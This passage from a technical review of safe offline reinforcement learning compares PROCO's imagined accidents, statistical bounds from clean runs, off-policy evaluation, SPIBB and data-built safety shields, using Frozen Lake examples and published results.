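The program has to flag all 100 recorded unsafe samples and between 10 and 30 percent of the safe samples. If it fails, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times. In one task, a robot had to stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards. The first program used that distance and flagged 2 percent of the safe samples. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40 percent. The third used 0.45 metres.

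PROCO then imagines accidents. It starts from recorded states, adds some random noise to the policy's actions, and predicts one step ahead. It keeps only the imagined steps that the program flags as unsafe, and learns danger values from these and the real data. For imagined steps, the update is

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)h(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{h(s),\; \max_{s' \in \hat T(s,a)} V_h(s')\Big\}.$$

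The danger values $h$ and $V_h$ work as in FISOR, except that the program determines whether $h(s)$ is positive. The networks predict a set of possible next states, $\hat T(s,a)$, and PROCO uses the most dangerous one. A predicted slide from cell 4 into the hole would raise the danger value of cell 4, and then of the cells that lead to it in the recorded data. The policy learns only from real data, so it doesn't imitate predicted behaviour.

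Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated robot tasks, 12 involving navigation and five involving speed limits. They used DSRL data with the unsafe samples removed, apart from the 100 per task that they kept for checking the program. They added PROCO to FISOR and two other offline methods, LSPC and CAPS. In the table, a cost of 1 is the limit for a method to count as safe:

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Safe tasks out of 17 |
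|---|---|---|---|
| behaviour cloning | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.57 | 7.84 | 1 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |

PROCO made all three methods much safer on average, but it also cut their rewards by half or more. Even the safest version had an average reported cost of 0.60. Xue and colleagues divide costs by 10, so this means a cost of about 6 per episode in a task that is supposed to allow none.

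The written rule accounts for most of the improvement. Using the program only to relabel the recorded data, with no imagined steps, cut FISOR's average cost from 10.70 to 1.27. Adding imagined steps reduced it further to 0.60.

Xue and colleagues also tested how much real accidents help by restoring some or all of the unsafe data. With 10 percent of it, FISOR's average cost was still about 6.9, compared with about 0.75 when they added PROCO. The choice became a trade-off only when they restored all the unsafe data, with FISOR alone earning more reward and FISOR with PROCO being safer.

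### When the rule or the predictions are wrong

When a rule leaves out a hazard, the 100 unsafe samples reveal the omission only if one of them contains that hazard. Otherwise, PROCO treats the hazard as safe in both real and imagined steps. Skipping the checks altogether raised the average cost from 0.60 to 1.45.

A correct rule can also fail if the learner can't observe the quantity it depends on. In one task, a walking robot had a speed limit, but the data gave its speed only at the end of each step, and it could break the limit during the step. A program that set its threshold 5 percent below the limit caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples, and one with a 10 percent margin caught 99. The language model then widened the margin to 15 percent.

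The requirement to flag at least 10 percent of the safe data may suit a robot that often passes close to hazards, but it can reject a correct rule when the expert is careful. On calm ice, the expert's six-move route never enters a hole, so an exact rule flags none of its cells and fails the check. A rule that also flags every cell next to a hole flags four of the six cells where the expert chooses a move, which is far too many. After ten failed attempts, PROCO uses the candidate closest to the required range, which here would be the exact rule, even though it failed the check.

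Prediction errors grow as the model imagines more steps ahead. Imagining two steps instead of one raised the average cost from 0.60 to 0.87, and imagining five raised it to 4.41. Almost all of the increase came from the navigation tasks, where the next state is harder to predict. This matters for expert data because, when an expert stays well away from hazards, one imagined step from a recorded state can't reach them. Xue and colleagues' data were easier because they came from policies that often broke the rules and still included states just before a violation.

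Assuming the worst of five predictions helps only if at least one of them is right. If no recorded run crossed slick ice, all five networks may predict that the agent can stop there. Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO can identify every doomed state if the true outcome is always among the predictions, but a designer can't confirm from the data that this condition holds.

Adding PROCO provably never makes a recorded state look safe if the original method rated it as dangerous, however bad the predictions are. This guarantee covers the danger values but not the agent's behaviour. On the walking task with the speed limit, adding PROCO raised LSPC's cost from 0.00 to 2.08 and CAPS's from 0.39 to 2.83, so both went from safe to unsafe.

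### Comparing the substitutes

If the designer can label the unsafe cells and knows where each move leads, a program can find the doomed states without any recorded runs. In the corridor, it would mark cell 5, then cell 4 because every move there leads to cell 5, and so on back to cell 2. The table compares this with the other sources of information:

| Source | What it costs | What can still go wrong |
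|---|---|---|
| recorded accidents | the harm they caused, or a log of near misses | the learner misses a doomed state, or rules out a cell with an untried exit |
| labels on cells | a survey of the grid, repeated whenever a hazard moves | the learner misses doomed states if it doesn't know where moves lead |
| written rules | a description of every hazard, and sensors that can detect it | the rule omits a hazard, or its safety margin blocks good routes |
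| imagined accidents | a rule or labels, and data from close to the hazards | the predictions are wrong where there are few data |

On weak-ice Frozen Lake, a rule like PROCO's wouldn't help, because PROCO's program can label only what the learner observes. But the designer could specify that the weak ice is equally likely to be in any of the nine interior cells and that stepping on it loses 100 points. If the learner also has a model of how its moves work, an ordinary planning program can then find the route around the edge, even though the expert never took it.

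## How sure can one be of safety before the agent is tried?

A planning program's route is only as safe as the designer's assumptions about the ice. A designer who doesn't want to test those assumptions on a real agent can use simple statistics to work out how large the risk could still be, given the recorded runs. Each answer holds only for a particular policy under particular conditions.

### Counting clean runs

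Suppose a policy has crossed a lake 300 times without a fall. If its true fall rate is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is below 5 percent whenever $p$ is 1 percent or more. The designer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the fall rate is below 1 percent. For $n$ clean runs and a confidence of $1-\alpha$, the bound is

$$p \le 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

After $n$ clean runs, the upper bound on a policy's chance of falling in a run is close to $3/n$ at 95 percent confidence. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. The exact formula also works at other confidence levels, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* notes as an advantage for small studies.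 At 99 percent confidence, 300 clean runs give a bound of 1.5 percent. Showing at 95 percent confidence that a policy falls less than once in a million runs takes about three million clean runs.

The bound applies only to the policy that generated the data, and only if no unsafe episodes were removed from the data. Zhou and Li's 10,000 safe expert episodes would give a bound of 0.03 percent, but the expert's policy entered an unsafe cell in 24.6 percent of episodes. A cloned policy also makes copying errors, which can raise the risk by up to $T\epsilon$ over $T$ steps.

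To judge a new route, a designer could instead count how often each of its moves led to a fall. If a move was tried 50 times without a fall, its risk is at most 5.8 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If a route has ten such moves, each with the highest risk its bound allows, the agent falls with probability $1 - 0.942^{10}$, or 45 percent. This figure is too low for 95 percent confidence in the whole route, because any of the ten bounds could be wrong. Setting each bound at 99.5 percent confidence fixes that and raises the figure to 65 percent.

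There is a much better way to combine the counts. Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, studies machines whose parts engineers have tested separately. If part $i$ works with probability $r_i$ and has passed all of its $n_i$ tests, the chance of that record is

$$\prod_i r_i^{n_i} \le \Big(\prod_i r_i\Big)^{\min_i n_i}.$$

The product on the right is the chance that every part works. If a machine has two parts, and one passes all six of its tests and the other all eight, this argument gives 90 percent confidence that the machine works at least 68.1 percent of the time. Multiplying separate limits for the two parts gives only 41.7 percent.

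On the ten-move route, 50 clean tries of each move count the same under this inequality as 50 clean trips along the whole route, so the bound on the total risk is 5.8 percent rather than 45 percent. If each of the ten moves had a risk of 5.8 percent, the chance of ten clean records would be about one in ten trillion.

The joint bound requires independent tries, no recorded falls on any of the moves, and a route that the designer chose before looking at the data. Suppose a grid has 100 moves, each with a 5.8 percent risk of a fall and 50 tries in the data. About five of them will have clean records by luck, and a learner that looks for clean records will pick those. If the expert never made a move, the bound on its risk is 100 percent, so counting gives no useful bound for any route that includes it.

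### Judging a new policy from old runs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from runs that another policy produced. A standard method is importance sampling, which, as Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) explain in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, reweights the recorded returns according to how likely each policy was to produce them. If $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy, run $\tau$ gets the weight

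$$w(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The transition probabilities cancel, so the method doesn't need to know how slippery the ice is.

The earlier dataset has 300 runs on a short icy route, 100 of which ended in a fall, and 300 on a safe long route. If a new policy always takes the short route, each short run gets a weight of 2 and each long run a weight of 0. The estimated fall rate is $100 \times 2/600$, or one third, which is correct.

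Now suppose that the behaviour policy always took the long route. Every run then has a weight of 0, and the estimated fall rate of the short route is also 0. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) calls the missing condition "full support", which requires the behaviour policy to sometimes take every action that the new policy might take. For tasks with a single decision, *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) shows that the estimate is off by exactly the expected reward from the unsupported actions, because the method in effect assigns them a reward of zero. This is cautious when rewards are positive, but when the designer is counting accidents, it amounts to assuming that the unsupported actions never cause one.

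With full support, the average weight should be close to 1. A lower average is a warning, and it estimates how often the new policy would stay within the recorded actions. Suppose a policy follows the expert's route on calm ice but goes right at (3,3) in 10 percent of runs, a move the expert never made. The average weight is 0.9, so the fall rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent. It is 10 percent if (3,4) is a hole, and 0 if the cell is solid and the agent continues safely from there.

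Long episodes make the estimate unreliable even with full support. Suppose a behaviour policy makes its usual move 90 percent of the time, and the new policy always makes that move. Over 100 steps, only about one recorded run in 38,000 matches the new policy throughout. A dataset of 1,000 runs would probably contain none, so the estimate would again be zero falls. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a result that improvement methods based on importance sampling need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Hanna and colleagues found that estimating $\pi_b$ from the same runs often reduces the error, because it corrects for actions that happened to occur too often or too rarely, though it can't supply outcomes for actions that never occurred.

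Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, show how much can depend on the missing outcomes. They examined ICU-Sepsis, a simulated hospital task built from patient records, in which a policy's value is the share of patients who survive. The records say too little about any treatment that doctors gave 20 times or fewer in a given state. By default, the benchmark assumes that such a treatment works like the average of the better-recorded ones. Alif and colleagues compared this with assuming that it kills the patient:

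| Policy | If rare treatments kill | If they work like the average | If they work as well as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| random treatment | 0.01 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| the doctors' own policy | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The first column is a lower bound regardless of the rare treatments' effects, provided that the benchmark is right about the common ones. This method uses pessimism to evaluate a policy instead of to train one. In a lake gridworld, it means counting every untried move as a fall.

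One policy is certain to be better than another if its lowest possible value is above the other's highest. Among comparisons that involved a policy using rare treatments, only 6.6 percent met this standard. Alif and colleagues also tested a version of the standard that assumes rare treatments have no hidden benefit, using a sepsis simulator whose rules they knew. None of 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong when they used the simulator's exact probabilities for the common treatments, but about one in ten was wrong across their simulated tests when they estimated those probabilities from data. Sampling error therefore still matters after the designer has allowed for missing actions.

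The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) concludes that when the data and the new policy overlap too little, the only honest options are to report bounds or restrict the policies considered.

### Doing no worse than before

Safe policy improvement restricts the policies. Its aim is a new policy $\pi$ for which

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $J$ is the expected discounted reward. With high probability, the new policy is at most $\zeta$ worse than the old one.

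An ordinary learner can meet this requirement if the data contain enough tries of every action in every state, but the number required by the known formulas is enormous. For a 5×5 grid with four moves, a highest possible return of 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, Laroche and colleagues' formula gives about 8.2 million tries of each move in each cell for $\zeta = 0.1$ and 95 percent confidence.

The SPIBB method changes the policy only where the data are plentiful. The designer sets a minimum number of tries for each action in a cell. If an action has fewer, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for it. The new policy gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the minimum. Suppose the old policy in some cell goes down 65 percent of the time, left 30 percent and right 5 percent, and the data contain 13, 6 and 1 tries. With a minimum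 of 5, the new policy still goes right 5 percent of the time, however good or bad that one try was, and puts the other 95 percent on whichever of "down" and "left" has the higher estimated value.

If "right" leads into a hole, the new policy keeps that risk. A variant lets the learner lower the probability of a rarely tried action but never raise it. The proof does not cover this variant, although it usually did better in experiments. When an expert always makes the same move in each cell, both versions return the expert's policy, provided the data contain enough tries of each of those moves.

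Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 5×5 grid where a move goes in the intended direction 75 percent of the time. The old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible one 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets and looked at both the average result and the worst 1 percent:

- Ordinary learning improved on the old policy on average, but its worst results were far below it, sometimes even with large datasets. The old policy made some moves so rarely that they appeared only once or twice, and a lucky outcome could make such a move look excellent.
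- A method that maximised the worst-case reward did worse still. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest, and ignored the goal.
- The SPIBB variant stayed above the old policy even in the worst 1 percent. The version with the proof did too, except for slight shortfalls with a low minimum count and only ten recorded runs.

These results are stronger evidence than the theorem. With a minimum count of 20 in this grid, the theorem's 95 percent confidence bound on the loss is more than 100, although no policy can lose more than 1.

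"Safe" here also refers only to reward, and this grid has no unsafe cells. In Gym Frozen Lake, suppose the old policy usually aims up at (1,3), as in the careful crossing that ends in a fall 18 percent of the time, but sometimes aims left. With enough data, SPIBB would aim left every time, because that earns more discounted reward. The fall rate would rise to about 22 percent, and the guarantee would still hold. A designer who wants the guarantee to cover falls has to include them in the reward.

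### A shield built from the record

Before the policy chooses an action, a shield removes those judged unsafe. Most shields require a model of the environment with known probabilities. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build one from a fixed dataset. The designer also supplies lists of unsafe cells and target cells, and a graph that shows where each move could lead but not how likely each outcome is.

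The program first estimates each transition probability from the data and puts an interval around it. For a move with $N$ recorded tries, the margin on either side is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta_T$ is that transition's share of the total allowed error. The program then works backwards from the holes and the goal, assuming the worst probabilities that the intervals permit:

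$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \min_{P \,\in\, \text{intervals}} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a').$$

The value is 1 at the goal and 0 in a hole, so $\underline{Q}(s,a)$ is a cautious estimate of the chance of reaching the goal without a fall. The shield allows an action only if this estimate is above $1-\theta$. Galesloot and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.2 for Frozen Lake and the total allowed error to 0.1, so with probability at least 90 percent, every action the shield allows has a true failure risk of at most 20 percent if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

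The intervals are wide because they have to cover every transition at once. An 8×8 slippery lake has up to 768 transitions, so 50 tries of a move give a margin of 31 percentage points. A slide into a hole that never happened in those 50 tries could still have a probability above 30 percent. If the designer bounded that one move alone, the upper limit would be 5.8 percent. Galesloot and colleagues chose this formula for its simplicity and note that tighter ones exist. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses one that would give 17.5 percent here.

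The shield depends heavily on the graph. On calm ice, each move has only one possible result, so the graph and the list of unsafe cells determine the whole shield without any recorded runs. The shield would forbid "right" at (3,3) on the hole lake and allow it on the solid lake only because the designer has labelled (3,4) differently. Without the graph, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, no number of tries can prove that a transition is impossible. They suggest assuming a minimum probability for any transition that exists. If that minimum is 1/3, as on the slippery lake, 50 tries would almost certainly include a slide, but if it is 1 percent, there is a 61 percent chance that they would not.

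Galesloot and colleagues combined the shield with SPIBB and with DUIPI, a method that penalises actions with uncertain values. For SPIBB, they first removed the forbidden actions from the old policy and spread their probability evenly over the allowed ones. They tested the methods on four tasks: an 8×8 Frozen Lake, a boat near a waterfall, a small Pacman maze with two ghosts, and randomly generated environments with traps. The old policies mixed a simple rule with random moves, so the data did not come from careful experts. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and plotted the average reward and the average of the worst ten results.

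With small datasets, the shielded methods usually did better on both measures, and the gain was larger in the worst runs. In Pacman, the worst shielded results were better than the unshielded average at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, where a fall has a negative reward, unshielded policies trained on little data scored below zero. Shielded policies scored just above zero, because they avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal. With large datasets, the two performed similarly.

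Galesloot and colleagues judge safety from these rewards and give no fall rates. A negative average shows that a policy sometimes fails, but a policy with a positive average may still fail sometimes. More data can make the shield less strict, because the intervals narrow and more actions pass the fixed threshold. In some tasks this lowered the score of the shielded old policy.

The theorem requires every state to have at least one action that passes. On the 4×4 slippery lake, this condition fails even with perfect knowledge, because every action at (2,3) has at least a one-in-three chance of a fall. When no action passes, the program allows the action closest to the threshold and any others nearly as good. With little data, the intervals are wide, so the best low-data results probably depend on this fallback more than on the theorem.

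The shield also checks each action without counting the risks already taken, so risks can add up over an episode, as they do under Fatemi and colleagues' caps. Ten allowed actions, each with a risk just under 20 percent, give an 89 percent chance of a fall. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this with a risk budget for the whole episode. The agent divides its budget among the places where it might land, and the shield allows only choices whose worst-case average risk stays within the budget. This keeps the total risk below the designer's limit if the intervals contain the true probabilities.

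The tests covered a media-streaming task, Pacman and a gridworld with bombs. When samples were few, shields built from estimates without intervals often missed the required safety level, while the new shields met it. On a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples were too small to build a shield. Each of three trained agents was tested for 15 episodes. Even 45 episodes without a fall would only put an upper bound of 6.4 percent on the fall rate, so the proof matters more than the tests. The data came from a simulator in which every action was tried in every state between 10 and 20,000 times, which a careful expert would not do on real ice.

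### The assumption that weak ice breaks

Suppose a designer has 300 expert runs on weak-ice Frozen Lake and wants to know how risky it is to walk straight along row 3 without seeing the patch. The true risk is 33 percent.

| Method | What it assumes | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| counting clean tries | the recorded tries are a fair sample of the risk the learner faces | the risk is at most 1.5 percent |
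| importance sampling | the expert chose its moves using only what the learner can see | the estimated risk is zero |
| SPIBB | the learner can run the old policy, and that policy is acceptable | copying the expert is safe |
| shield | the designer has labelled the unsafe cells and knows where moves can lead | the answer depends on the labels |

All four methods assume that the result of a move depends only on the action and what the learner can see. The expert went straight in about 200 of the 300 runs, so the data contain about 200 or more safe tries of each move along row 3, and the joint bound is 1.5 percent. But the expert made those moves only when it could see that the ice would hold.

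Importance sampling gives no warning either. The expert goes straight two thirds of the time, so each straight run has a weight of 1.5 and the average weight is 1, as expected with full support.

In SPIBB, the old policy is safe only if the agent can see the patch. Estimating that policy from the recorded counts, as Galesloot and colleagues do, produces the same unsafe average as cloning.

A designer who suspects a hidden cause can report a range instead of a single number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods that assume the hidden cause changes the odds of each recorded action by at most a factor of $\Gamma$, then compute the best and worst values consistent with that limit. On this lake, no finite $\Gamma$ is large enough, because at the start the expert never moves right when the patch is directly ahead and always moves right otherwise. The bound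 $1-C$ allows for a hidden patch, but it requires paired runs and a calibrated model.

The shield can work here if the designer knows where the patch might be. It allows the straight crossing if the designer labels no cells because none is always unsafe. Labeling all nine interior cells keeps the agent on the edge, where it can't fall. But the expert never recorded a move in row 1 or row 5, so SPIBB has no useful policy to copy there, and the agent would choose at random among the allowed moves until it reached the goal.
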